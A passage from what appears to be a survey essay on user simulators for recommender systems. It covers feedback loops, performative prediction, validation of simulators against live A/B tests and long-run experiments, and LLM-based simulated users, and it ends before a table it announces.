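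A recommender simulator has the same weakness. Suppose viewers in the logs pick the top item 40% of the time, and the simulator's author treats that rate as fixed. Viewers may pick the top item because the old recommender usually put something good there. If a new recommender fills the top place with whatever keeps people up latest, some viewers will learn to skip it, the rate will fall, and the simulator will overestimate the new recommender's influence. The author can add the viewer's trust in the list as a latent state that rises and falls with experience, but then has to find out how fast trust changes.

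For learned simulators, a second version of the simulation lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* adds a term for the distance between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. In a similar bound that Fan and Ramadge cite from earlier work, this distance counts twice as much as an equal amount of simulator error, and its effect also grows with the square of the effective horizon. These bounds therefore give no useful guarantee for a very different recommender, even if the simulator is perfect on last year's data. They also assume that people follow fixed rules and that the old data only cover some situations badly. Lucas's objection is that the rules themselves may change.

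Both problems are smaller when the policy changes only slightly. A simulator fitted to the current feed is more credible for a feed that shows 5% more sleep clips than for one that an AI system writes from scratch.

### Two explanations for one log

A log may also fit two opposite accounts of what goes on inside users. Suppose an app offers every viewer one sleep clip each evening and records who watches it. Here are two accounts of the viewers:

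- *Fixed tastes.* Each viewer has a constant probability of watching. It differs from viewer to viewer and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.
- *Habit.* All viewers start out the same, with a 50% chance. After n evenings on which a viewer has watched k times, the chance of watching the next clip is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Under the habit account, someone who watched on the first evening has a two-in-three chance of watching on the second. The fixed-tastes account gives the same figure, because people who watched once are more likely to be the keen ones. After two evenings of watching, both accounts give three in four. In fact they assign the same probability to every possible log, however many viewers it covers and however long it runs. (The habit rule has the same arithmetic as the police urn of Ensign and colleagues.)

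The accounts' predictions differ once the app does something new. Suppose it plays the sleep clip automatically for ten evenings, everyone watches it, and viewers then choose for themselves again. If tastes are fixed, half of them will watch on the eleventh evening, as before, but if watching forms a habit, 11 in 12 will.

Recorded data often can't show how users would have responded to something the system didn't do, and Mladenov and colleagues give this kind of gap as a reason for using simulators. But a simulator fitted to the same records has the same gap, which its author fills by choosing one account of how users respond. An experiment can settle the matter by playing the clip automatically for a random group of viewers for a few evenings, then using their later choices to test whether the exposure changed them.

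### Policies that exploit the simulator

So far the policy has been fixed in advance. When a developer uses the simulator to choose or train the policy, the simulator's errors no longer average out, because policies whose scores are inflated by those errors are more likely to be selected. Suppose 100 candidate recommenders are equally good, and the simulator's error for each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring candidate will on average look 2.5 points better than it is. With only two candidates, the average overestimate would be 0.6 points.

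Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average accuracy is therefore the wrong goal for a simulator. A model can be right about 99% of transitions and wrong about one that a policy can learn to reach again and again. They propose judging a simulator by its largest error over all the policies of interest, and they train it against an opponent:

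1. Fit the simulator to the available data.
2. Train a second policy whose reward is the simulator's error, so that it seeks out the situations the simulator gets most wrong.
3. Collect real data in those situations, add them to the training set and repeat.

On five control tasks, such as making a jointed figure hop, this method cut the error in the hardest situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. On the pendulum task, the average error rose while the error in the hard situations fell by more than half; the method is designed to make this trade. Policies trained in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible performance on four tasks, while ordinary simulators produced useless policies for three of them. Singh's audit also found that accuracy doesn't guarantee a usable policy. Eighteen adjusted copies of the robot simulator predicted the test physics better than the original at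 one and eight steps, yet 13 produced policies that failed.

Step 3 is the difficult one when people are involved. Dann and colleagues' "real" environments were physics programs, in which an opponent can crash a thousand times without harming anyone. In the video app, the opponent would have to show real viewers whatever the simulator models least accurately, perhaps twelve hours of clips about insomnia.

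Agents can also learn to exploit simulated users that run on language models. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained a customer-service agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. In one version the customer's replies were very predictable (a temperature of 0.1, where temperature controls how random the model's wording is), and in the other they were more varied (a temperature of 1.0). The agent trained with predictable customers earned higher rewards, and its score with DeepSeek customers stayed high. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's score on shopping tasks peaked after 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with varied customers held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. A developer who looked only at the training simulator would have chosen the worse agent. Testing with GPT-4.1 exposed the problem, but an agent could pass that test and still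 depend on quirks that the two models share and real customers lack.

### When repeated retraining settles down

One reply to these worries is that some loops provably calm down, whatever the details. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, repeated retraining settles on a performatively stable model if

εβ/c < 1.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the data or the parameters. Training uses this slope to decide which way to adjust the model. The number c is the minimum curvature of the loss; the larger it is, the faster the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The condition therefore holds when people react weakly to the model and the data make it clear which model fits best.

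Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/c, according to a theorem in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). In the coin example from the first section, each round left a fifth of the distance, so three rounds nearly reached the stable model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition for this guarantee when only some of the data respond to the model. If half the data don't respond, people's reactions can be twice as strong before the guarantee fails. But outside events can then move the stable point while the model is still approaching it.

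The condition is closely related to the monthly loop. In an example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), a model with parameter θ produces data at 1 + εθ. When β equals c, full retraining sets the next parameter to 1 + εθ, which is the monthly loop with ε in place of a. Retraining settles when ε is 0.98, but no stable point exists when ε is 1.00. To use the guarantee, a developer has to know whether the service meets the condition, and a year of data may not show that.

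In the coin example, the stable model was nearly as good as the best one, but that isn't guaranteed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. This happens when εβ/c lies between ½ and 1, so retraining is guaranteed to converge to that model.

When the condition fails, retraining can make a model's predictions swing back and forth forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives the example of an outcome that is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. A model refitted to the latest outcome predicts 0, then 1, then 0 again. Thresholds like this are common. For example, a school may give extra help only to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, so the real chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off.

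The paper's solution is to use many models instead of one. A developer runs a learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, keeps all the models it produces, and picks one at random for each prediction. This mixture is approximately stable however people respond, and the approximation improves with more rounds. The developer doesn't need to know ε. But the result guarantees only that no single model would have predicted the resulting data much better, and a feed could meet that guarantee while its viewers slept less and less.

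### Using a feedback model that is wrong

A developer can also accept that the simulator is wrong and ask how much the mistake costs. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, analyse a procedure with three steps:

1. Deploy a range of different models and record the data that each one produces.
2. Fit a simple formula for how the data depend on the model.
3. Choose the model that would do best if the formula were true.

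They prove that the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most 2(M + S). M is the largest gap, over all candidate models, between the true performative risk and the risk that the best-fitting formula predicts. More data doesn't reduce M. S is the largest error from fitting the formula to a limited sample of n observations, and for many problems it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

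In a variant of their coin example, the true chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ², where θ is the published prediction. The developer wrongly assumes 0.5 + bθ, with no squared term. Given plenty of data from predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting b is 0.175, and the formula recommends a prediction of 0.635, against a true optimum of 0.634. A developer who ignored feedback would predict 0.5, and one who kept retraining would settle at 0.595. The wrong formula does better than both because it captures the main effect, that higher predictions produce more heads.

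Methods that assume no formula avoid M but need far more data. For one such method that Lin and Zrnic cite, cutting the error bound to a tenth takes about a million times as much data when the model has five parameters, whereas cutting S to a tenth takes a hundred times as much. In Lin and Zrnic's own experiments on artificial data, the plug-in method quickly reached a low risk and then stopped improving. The more wrong the formula was, the higher the risk at which it levelled off.

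The first step limits what the method can do before a release, because it needs data that a company with a new kind of product doesn't have, such as results from trying many versions of its feed on random groups of users. Lin and Zrnic also treat observations as independent and immediate, though they acknowledge that real populations take time to react. Because M is the largest gap over all candidates, a company that considers only modest changes to its feed gets a better guarantee than one that also considers radical changes.

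### A range from many simulators

If several simulators fit the records, a developer can run all of them and report the spread. For the monthly loop, two settings matched to within a quarter of a minute in the first year. The one with a = 0.98 gives 19 extra minutes after two years and 46 after ten, while the one with a = 1.00 and the smaller push gives 22 and 109. The range at two years is narrow enough to be useful. But with the first setting the feed never adds an hour a night, and with the second it does so after five and a half years.

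Changing one component of a simulator is often easy. *SimRec* (2026) compared different language models playing shoppers who talk to a product recommender. Replacing Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi-K2.6 raised the share of relevant products among the first 100 results by 0.78 percentage points, but lowered the share of searches with a relevant product in first place by 1.66 points. Replacing it with GLM-5.1 raised both. If the scores of two recommender versions differ by less than such a swap changes them, the simulation gives little reason to prefer either version.

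Lin and Zrnic suggest combining several candidate feedback models, with weights estimated from the data. This can't help with candidates that fit the data equally well, such as the fixed-tastes and habit accounts, so the forecast should show their results separately.

The spread is also likely to be too narrow. Singh found that disagreement among five predictors was a good guide to which 100-step forecasts had the largest errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from a well-calibrated estimate. The predictors shared most of their network and were trained on the same recordings, so they tended to make the same mistakes. User simulators that all leave out friends, rival apps or the option to quit would agree with one another for the same reason. Adding deliberately extreme users, like those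 of Yao and colleagues, can widen the range, but it can't add a mechanism that all the simulators lack.

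## Have simulators' forecasts been checked against live systems?

Alibaba, Google, Shopify and Amazon have all compared simulated users with real ones on live services. Several of these comparisons found good agreement, but they cover single visits or ordinary A/B tests, while a habit such as late-night viewing takes months to develop. The evidence covering months comes from experiments on real people, and a simulator of slow feedback should reproduce the results of those experiments.

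### What counts as a check

Researchers call a simulator validated on very different grounds. This table orders them from weakest to strongest.

| Level of evidence | What the simulator has to do | What it can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Produce behaviour that a judge finds lifelike | Anything a judge can't see |
| Known patterns | Match overall figures, such as the average length of a visit | Who does what, and why |
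| Held-out logs | Predict recorded behaviour that the developer kept out of the fitting | Reactions to things the old system never did |
| A/B result | Predict the difference between two versions for real users | Changes slower than the test |
| Months under a new policy | Predict how users and the retrained system develop after a release | Later periods and other policies |

Many papers report several levels of evidence. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o to rate how human their simulated users seemed, and the score on film data was about 4.6 out of 5. The score shows only that the users seem plausible. The paper also compares the simulated users with real A/B tests, which is much better evidence.

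A simulator can be poor at predicting individual actions and still do fairly well at the harder task of predicting A/B results. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) tested language models on 31,865 recorded shopping sessions. Prompted models reproduced the shopper's next action only 11.86% of the time, and a model trained further on such records did so 17.26% of the time. Yet Shopify's simulated shoppers predicted the direction of about three-quarters of A/B results. Mistakes about individual shoppers can cancel out in a comparison if they are equally common under both versions of a page.

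### Fitting a simulator to records

Developers calibrate simulators in several ways.

- *Matching summary figures.* The developer runs the simulator, compares its averages with the log (say, a visit of 14 minutes against a real 11), changes a parameter and runs it again.
- *Maximising likelihood.* A fitting program looks for the parameters that make the recorded behaviour most probable, as in RecSim NG.
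- *Fooling a classifier.* One neural network generates behaviour while a second learns to tell it from real behaviour. The first improves until the second can no longer tell them apart reliably.
- *Correcting the output.* The developer leaves the simulator alone and fits a formula that converts its predictions into more realistic ones.

A good fit by any of these methods shows only that the simulator matches behavior under the policies in the log. The fixed-tastes and habit accounts in the previous section could therefore fit equally well and still lead to different forecasts. More varied data would help more than a better method of fitting, because a log from a system that tried many policies records how people respond to change.

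Even then, whoever builds the simulator has to assume that the responses last. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) question whether such assumptions about behaviour are reliable in simulations of children, whose use of video and social apps particularly concerns regulators.

### A search engine trained on simulated customers

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, trained a search policy on simulated customers and then tried it on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace.

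1. They had a random policy rank search results for some real customers and recorded about 400 million interactions.
2. They trained a neural network to generate customers and search requests. Ordinary versions of the method produced mostly the commonest types of customer, so they added terms that rewarded a realistic spread.
3. They used the classifier method to learn when customers buy, turn the page or leave. They learned the platform's policy at the same time, so that the simulated customers would also respond sensibly to other policies.
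4. They trained a new search policy by trial and error on the simulated customers, with a reward for each purchase.

The random policy in step 1 was valuable because customers' reactions to it provide more information than their reactions to a system that always shows what it predicts they will buy.

Shi and colleagues also had to deal with policies that exploit the simulator. They noticed that the simulator was more accurate for policies close to the historical one, so they cut the reward whenever the policy's outputs were larger than most of those in the log. On the real Taobao, policies trained with this penalty led to more sales than those trained without it.

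In the live A/B test, customers bought something on 10.1% of result pages under the new policy, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% under two policies learned directly from the logs. This shows that the simulator was useful, but not that its forecasts were accurate, because the published figures don't compare a predicted purchase rate with the actual one. A wrong model can still lead to a better policy, as Lin and Zrnic's coin example showed.

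Shi and colleagues don't give the length of the live test, and their simulation covers only short episodes. Each episode ends when the simulated customer buys something or leaves, and the next customer is drawn from the same fixed distribution regardless of what the search engine did before. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly criticises the simulator because the system's actions don't affect the user's next round.

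Shi and colleagues tested policies against conditions a month later, but they used a second simulator fitted to the later data. A policy trained in a simulator built by simple imitation did worse than a random policy after a month. The policy trained in their own simulator lost its advantage more slowly.

### A forecast for new users of YouTube Music

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring a forecast's accuracy. New users of YouTube Music scroll through a list of artists and select those they like, and a policy decides which artists to show next. Testing a poor policy on real people is risky because each person signs up only once.

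The researchers needed simulated newcomers with realistic tastes, but real newcomers have no listening history. They therefore took the artists that each existing user had played most in their first weeks and treated those as the user's true tastes at sign-up. They trained one neural network to generate similar sets of tastes and another to predict how people with given tastes respond to each artist and when they stop scrolling. The simulated users then went through sign-up on YouTube Music's real software, with their data kept separate from real users' data.

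Hsu and colleagues fitted the simulator to data from an older policy and used it to forecast the effect of a new one, which favoured artists that people were more likely to select. They also ran a live experiment, and YouTube Music later launched the new policy. The table shows changes relative to the older policy for one country and one type of device, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

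| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation's forecasts were off from the post-launch figures by 0.19 and 0.24 percentage points. They were more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have been off by 1.17 and 0.78 points.

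The simulation also came closer to the post-launch figures than the live experiment did, but this doesn't mean simulation is more accurate in general. The live experiment's wide intervals contain those figures, and more real users would have narrowed the intervals. Adding simulated users also narrows an interval, but it reduces only random noise, not errors in the simulator's rules. The post-launch figures could also be off, because they come from a before-and-after comparison that assumes people's behaviour was otherwise stable.

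A second test was less convincing. Hsu and colleagues simulated nine settings for how widely the policy should range across different kinds of music. The setting that did best raised selections by 2.35% in simulation but by only 0.79% in a large live experiment, with a margin of error of about two points. Some shortfall is normal when a developer picks the highest of nine noisy estimates. The simulation did rank three of the settings in the same order as the large experiment, while three smaller slices of that experiment gave three different orders. But a random guess would get the order right one time in six, and the top two settings differed by only 0.04 points in the live results.

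Hsu and colleagues expect a simulator to be informative about a new policy if its training data are varied and the policy isn't radically different from earlier ones. Both conditions held here. The comparison goes beyond an A/B test to an actual launch, but the forecast covers only one sign-up session per person, not what they listened to a year later.

### Simulated shoppers and past A/B tests

In 2026, three teams compared users simulated by language models with large collections of past A/B tests. Li, Malik and colleagues, in *SimGym*, simulated shoppers at online Shopify stores. Hut and Masoero, in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated Amazon customers viewing marketing material. Bougie and colleagues simulated users of a food recommendation platform.

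| Study | Real tests | What the tests changed | Agreement with real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 50 | The look and layout of a shop | Right direction in 77% of shops; correlation of 0.55 between predicted and actual effects |
| Hut and Masoero | 67 | Marketing text, images and layout | Right direction in 70% of tests; effects much too large |
| Bougie and colleagues | 55 | The recommendation strategy | Highest rank correlation among the simulators they compared |

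To simulate a shop's customers, Li and colleagues sort its past visits into five groups by behaviour. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then turns records of typical visitors into profiles covering traits such as price sensitivity and interest in ethical products. For each shop, 600 agents with these profiles browse both versions in a real web browser, and the researchers count how many put something in the cart. The profiles come from visits outside the A/B test, so the agents have no access to its result.

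If half of a merchant's redesigns help and half hurt, and the simulator is right 77% of the time about each kind, keeping only the designs it predicts will help would raise the share that help from 50% to 77%. That would make it valuable for screening ideas. But the confidence interval for the 77% runs from 66% to 87%, and with a correlation of 0.55 between predicted and actual effects, the predictions account for only about 30% of the variation in the actual effects.

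Most of the agents' accuracy depended on data about the shop's real customers. When Li and colleagues removed the shopper profiles, the agents got the direction right in only 44% of shops. Agents without a memory of earlier steps got it right in 42%, and many got stuck revisiting the same pages. A developer who builds plausible shoppers without such customer data can't assume the same accuracy.

Li and colleagues also chose shops that favoured the method, with plenty of traffic and substantial visual changes. Most of Hut and Masoero's tests had small effects. Their agents led to the same conclusion as the real experiment (worth launching, harmful or inconclusive) in 41% of tests, not far above the 33% expected by chance.

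Random variation between runs is another limit. In *SimGym*, an earlier version of the Shopify work, Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) compared customers in 20 shops before and after a redesign, without random assignment. When they resampled two runs with identical settings and 700 agents per shop, the runs agreed on the direction of the effect in only about 73% of shops.

Hut and Masoero tried to correct their agents' exaggerated reactions. For a period before each experiment, they had the agents predict customers' clicks without seeing the actual ones. They then fitted a formula to convert those predictions into the real click rates, and applied it to the agents' predictions for the experiment. On 16 tests, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, after an adjustment for noise in the real results.

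The correction adjusts only for how much people click in general, because nobody had seen the new material in the earlier period. Suppose agents click on 20% of banners and real customers click on 2%. The simplest correction divides the agents' rates by ten, so a simulated rise from 20% to 26% becomes a rise from 2% to 2.6%, but the real rise might be zero. Most of the real effects were small, so forecasting no effect for every test would also have produced a small squared error. The 77-fold improvement is therefore weak evidence that the corrected agents can distinguish good material from bad.

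All 67 tests had already been run, and Hut and Masoero knew which customers had taken part. Someone forecasting a new experiment would also have to predict who will take part, which Hut and Masoero call the main missing piece for practical use.

Bougie and colleagues then deployed a recommender with the settings their simulator had ranked highest. In the live logs, the average viewing ratio was 0.589, compared with 0.521 for the original settings and 0.535 for settings chosen by a standard offline score. This fits one argument for simulation made by Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, that simple offline scores often correlate poorly with live results. Bougie and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

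One version of the simulator runs 30 days of each agent's daily life before the agent uses the recommender. Those days only supply context, such as routines and moods, so they are not a month-long forecast.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* argues that replacing real users with a model's predictions identifies a change's effect only under assumptions that random assignment of real users doesn't need. A good record on 50 redesigns supports those assumptions for the next redesign of the same kind. It gives much less support for a feature without precedent, or for effects that take longer to appear than the tests lasted. Li and colleagues' shoppers visit only once and the shop never learns from them, so their 77% is not evidence about feedback from one visit to the next.

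### Return visits and real software

A long-run simulator has to predict whether people come back. At the 2021 ACM RecSys conference, James McInerney and colleagues at Netflix presented Accordion, a simulator in which the timing of a user's next visit depends on the user's history and the quality of the recommendations. They trained it on data from two real services and found that it was more sensitive than other simulators to changes in a recommender's settings and to simulated A/B tests. A simulator needs this sensitivity to compare recommenders, but it can respond strongly to a change and still get the direction of the effect wrong. Accordion's evidence comes from logs of past visits, so it doesn't show whether the simulator can forecast the effects of a new policy.

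Facebook's Web-Enabled Simulation, which Ahlgren and colleagues described in 2020, runs bots on the platform's own code, isolated from real users. Hsu and colleagues name it as a rare earlier case of simulated users on production software and give scams and spam as examples of what it simulates. If a bot playing a scammer can message thousands of strangers in an hour, it has exposed a real flaw in the platform, even if it behaves nothing like a human scammer. But how simulated victims react, and whether they grow more careful over the following months, still depends on the bots' rules. Ahlgren and colleagues set out a research programme and its uses within Facebook, and didn't measure the accuracy of any forecast of how users change.

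### Slow effects in experiments on real people

In *Focusing on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang measured how Google's users gradually learn to ignore search ads or pay more attention to them. An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this learning. If a group shown extra ads clicks on a smaller share of the ads it sees after three months, the extra ads may be less relevant, or people may have stopped looking at ads.

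Their solution was to compare people who see the same thing today but have different histories. One group gets the extra advertisements every day. On each day, a fresh set of users gets them for that day only. An example with invented click rates shows what this adds:

| Group on day 90 | Share of advertisements clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary advertisements throughout | 2.2% |
| Extra advertisements today only | 2.0% |
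| Extra advertisements for 90 days | 1.8% |

The first two rows differ by the immediate effect, and the last two by the effect of what people have learned. In a simulator, the choice model has to reproduce the immediate effect, and the transition model has to reproduce the learned one. A simulator fitted only to the total effect could get both wrong and still match the total.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked drove the learning. They used the results to build a formula that predicts the long-term effect from measurements available early in an experiment. Google then halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search. Unlike any of the simulators above, the formula is based on learning observed over months, but it doesn't simulate users or model retraining.

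Wilhelm and colleagues (2018) ran the YouTube experiment on varied recommendations that helped motivate the chocolate-and-kale model, and Ie and colleagues describe its slow effects as persistent. A simulator of the sleepless viewer's video app should reproduce both findings before anyone trusts its six-month forecast. Reproducing them wouldn't prove the simulator right about sleep clips, but failing to reproduce them would be a good reason not to rely on the forecast.

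### Filter bubbles outside the simulator

Field experiments on variety agree with some simulations and contradict others. On Spotify, Holtz and colleagues (2020) found that personalised podcast recommendations increased listening by 29%, made each person's listening about 12% less diverse, and made listening across all users about 6% more diverse. Chaney and colleagues' simulation had predicted that users would become more alike, not less, and in Barlacchi and colleagues' Last.fm simulation, listeners who followed more recommendations had more even habits. At an online retailer, by contrast, Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations concentrated total sales on fewer products, as in the Amazon simulation. Differences between podcasts, music and shopping, and between the measures used, may explain part of the disagreement.

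Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) studied political content on YouTube using what they call counterfactual bots. The bots first watch the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube treats them like that person. One bot then keeps following the person's actual choices, while the others follow simple rules, such as always picking a recommended video. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people did, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When a bot switched to moderate content, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while the home page changed more slowly.

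These results are hard to reconcile with a simulated recommender that keeps pushing users towards an extreme. They are compatible with Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' choosy viewers, whose own preferences limit what the recommender can do. But the bots, like Yao and colleagues' test users, have no opinions to change, so the study can't detect changes in viewers' tastes.

Experiments on people can detect such shifts if the shifts happen fast enough. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The change altered what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Liu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people slanted or balanced recommendations on a YouTube-like site and found only limited effects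 on their opinions.

Other experiments did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile partisan content people saw on X for ten days, which moved their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In a seven-week experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching back had no comparable effect. People had started following conservative activists under the algorithm and kept following them afterwards.

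That asymmetry is a useful test for simulators. If a simulated user's state contains only current interests, which fade when the feed changes, the user will drift back after the switch. To reproduce what happened on X, a simulator needs to include which accounts each user follows. The asymmetry also limits what Guess and colleagues' result can show, since turning off an algorithm after years of use may leave its earlier effects in place.

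Even three months may be too short. Suppose a feed moves opinions by half a point a month, and an experiment can detect only shifts of at least two points. After three months, the shift is 1.5 points, too small to detect. After two years, it is 12 points if the growth continues, or still 1.5 if it stopped in month three. The experiments so far make fast, strong polarisation from feeds unlikely, but they can't distinguish a small effect that keeps growing from one that stops.

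Pappalardo and colleagues point out another problem with every experiment of this kind on a social network. The control group still sees posts from friends whose feeds the algorithm ranks, so the groups are never fully separate. If the algorithm changes what everybody writes, both groups change, and comparing them does not reveal the effect.

### The missing forecast over months

None of these studies recorded a simulator's forecast before a release and then scored it against changes over the several months after it, which would be the strongest level of evidence. Companies may have done this without publishing the results. OpenAI has scored forecasts for its chatbots, but they rely on replayed conversations, in which users' behavior can't change.

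To check a simulator's forecast against a live system, a company would have to freeze the simulator and its predicted figures before release, then keep a random group of users on the old policy for months and retrain the old and new systems on separate data. It should then compare the forecast's accuracy with that of simple alternatives, such as assuming that the effect measured in the second week will last unchanged.

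Even one successful forecast would be little evidence of how often a simulator is right. Li and colleagues had 50 A/B tests and could still only place their simulator's accuracy between 66% and 87%. A company that made one major release every three months, and followed each for long enough to score the forecast, would need more than twelve years to collect 50 results.

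## Can language models stand in for human users?

A language model can play a shopper, a film viewer or an annoyed airline customer, and unlike a user built from equations, it can write a reply. Several studies have compared such simulated users with real people, but only over single sessions. The simulated users take roughly the same course through a session as people do, but they are more cooperative and vary less from one to another.

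### Persona, memory, reflection and action

*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) identifies RecAgent, from 2023, as the earliest framework to use language models as a recommender's users. Agent4Rec followed in the same year, and later systems still use its basic design. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*, used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to play 1,000 film viewers, each with four parts:

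- *Persona.* The researchers took 25 films from a real person's ratings and had the model summarise that person's tastes in words. From the same records they calculated three traits: activity (how many films the person rated), conformity (how close the ratings were to everyone else's) and diversity (how many genres they covered).
- *Memory.* The program stores what the viewer saw, watched and rated, along with how satisfied and tired the viewer felt. It retrieves the relevant entries for each decision.
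- *Reflection.* After a set number of actions, the program has the model review these memories and write an assessment of the viewer's satisfaction and fatigue.
- *Action.* The viewer sees four films per page, chooses which to watch, rates them, and then turns the page or leaves. After at most five pages, the program interviews the viewer about the service.

In RecSim's terms, the persona and memory hold the user's state, the action step is the choice model, and reflection serves as part of the transition model. The difference is that the rules depend on the prompt and on whatever the language model learned in training, instead of being written as equations.

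Zhang and colleagues tested the simulated viewers by giving each one 20 films, only some of which the real person had watched. When the person had watched ten of the 20, 69% of the viewers' picks were correct, but this fell to 21% when the person had watched only two. The published accuracy and recall imply that the viewers picked about 11 films in the first case and still picked about nine in the second. Some of the wrong picks may be films the person would have enjoyed but never came across, though probably not most of them.

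If retraining in a closed loop makes a recommender worse, real viewers will watch less of what it offers. Simulated viewers who accept almost as much of a bad list as of a good one will hide much of that decline. Zhang and colleagues reply that the recommenders in their simulations mostly offered suitable films, but a feedback test is meant to check whether that remains true after retraining.

The researchers also removed every film whose genre the language model got wrong, to keep the model from inventing details. A streaming service could not leave out new releases just because the model got their genres wrong.

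### Fifteen rounds of shopping

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated shoppers to compare two kinds of recommender. A traditional recommender gives each product an ID number and scores the products against the shopper's history. A generative recommender represents each product as a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and recommends a product by generating its codes one at a time, as a language model generates words. A gel pen might be "stationery, pens, gel", although the real codes are learned and have no labels.

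The simulation, RecLoop, starts from the Amazon records of 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys. For a shopper who has been buying notebooks, one cycle goes like this:

1. The recommender reads the shopper's history and returns five products.
2. The program writes a prompt containing the shopper's profile, recent choices with the reasons for them, and the five products.
3. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, picks one of the five and gives a reason.
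4. The program adds the choice to the shopper's history and memory.
5. When every shopper has chosen, the researchers retrain the recommender on the longer histories, and the next cycle begins.

After every five cycles, the language model also reviews the shopper's whole history and updates the profile, keeping the original profile as an anchor.

Yang and colleagues ran 15 cycles and measured the five-product lists that shoppers saw, not what they bought. One measure is the entropy of product categories in a list, which is 0 when all five products come from one category and 1.61 when each comes from a different one. Another is coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one shopper's list. The table shows two more measures, the average Jaccard index between shoppers' lists and the Gini coefficient of how often each product appears. For lists of five, a Jaccard index of 0.11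 means that two shoppers' lists share one product, and 0.25 means they share two.

| Recommender | Kind | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient for toys, first and last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598, 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569, 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933, 0.970 |
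| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903, 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, and category entropy also fell more steeply at first under the traditional recommenders. The results for toys are less clear. OneRec finished with the most overlap between shoppers, and both generative recommenders finished with more concentrated exposure than either traditional one. Their exposure was also more concentrated at the start, so the feedback loop changed it less, but the level of concentration still matters to toy makers whose products nobody sees.

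The generative recommenders also came to draw on fewer regions of the catalogue, which the product lists only partly show. With TIGER on office products, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. The variety of the finest codes fell much less, so shoppers still saw different products within those regions. Larger models continued to draw on more regions. On toys, the 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec was still using 129 of 256 opening codes at the end, compared with 63 for the half-billion-parameter version.

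The shoppers in RecLoop must take one of the five products every time. They can't leave or buy something they found elsewhere, so the study resembles Park and colleagues' stress test, in which every recommendation counts as watched. Yang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not calibrate the shoppers against real ones. They therefore present the results as a controlled comparison of recommenders, not an estimate of how severe narrowing would be in reality. They varied the recommender, the codes and the model's size, but not the kind of shopper. A simple logit rule might have produced the same ranking with much less computation.

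### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely simulated users resemble people. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI customer-service agent handles requests such as rebooking a flight or arranging a return, while a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer instead, across all 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language models. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

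The resemblance index runs from 0 to 100 and is the unweighted average of six scores. In the table below, the middle column shows how well separate groups of people match one another, and the last column shows the best simulator's score.

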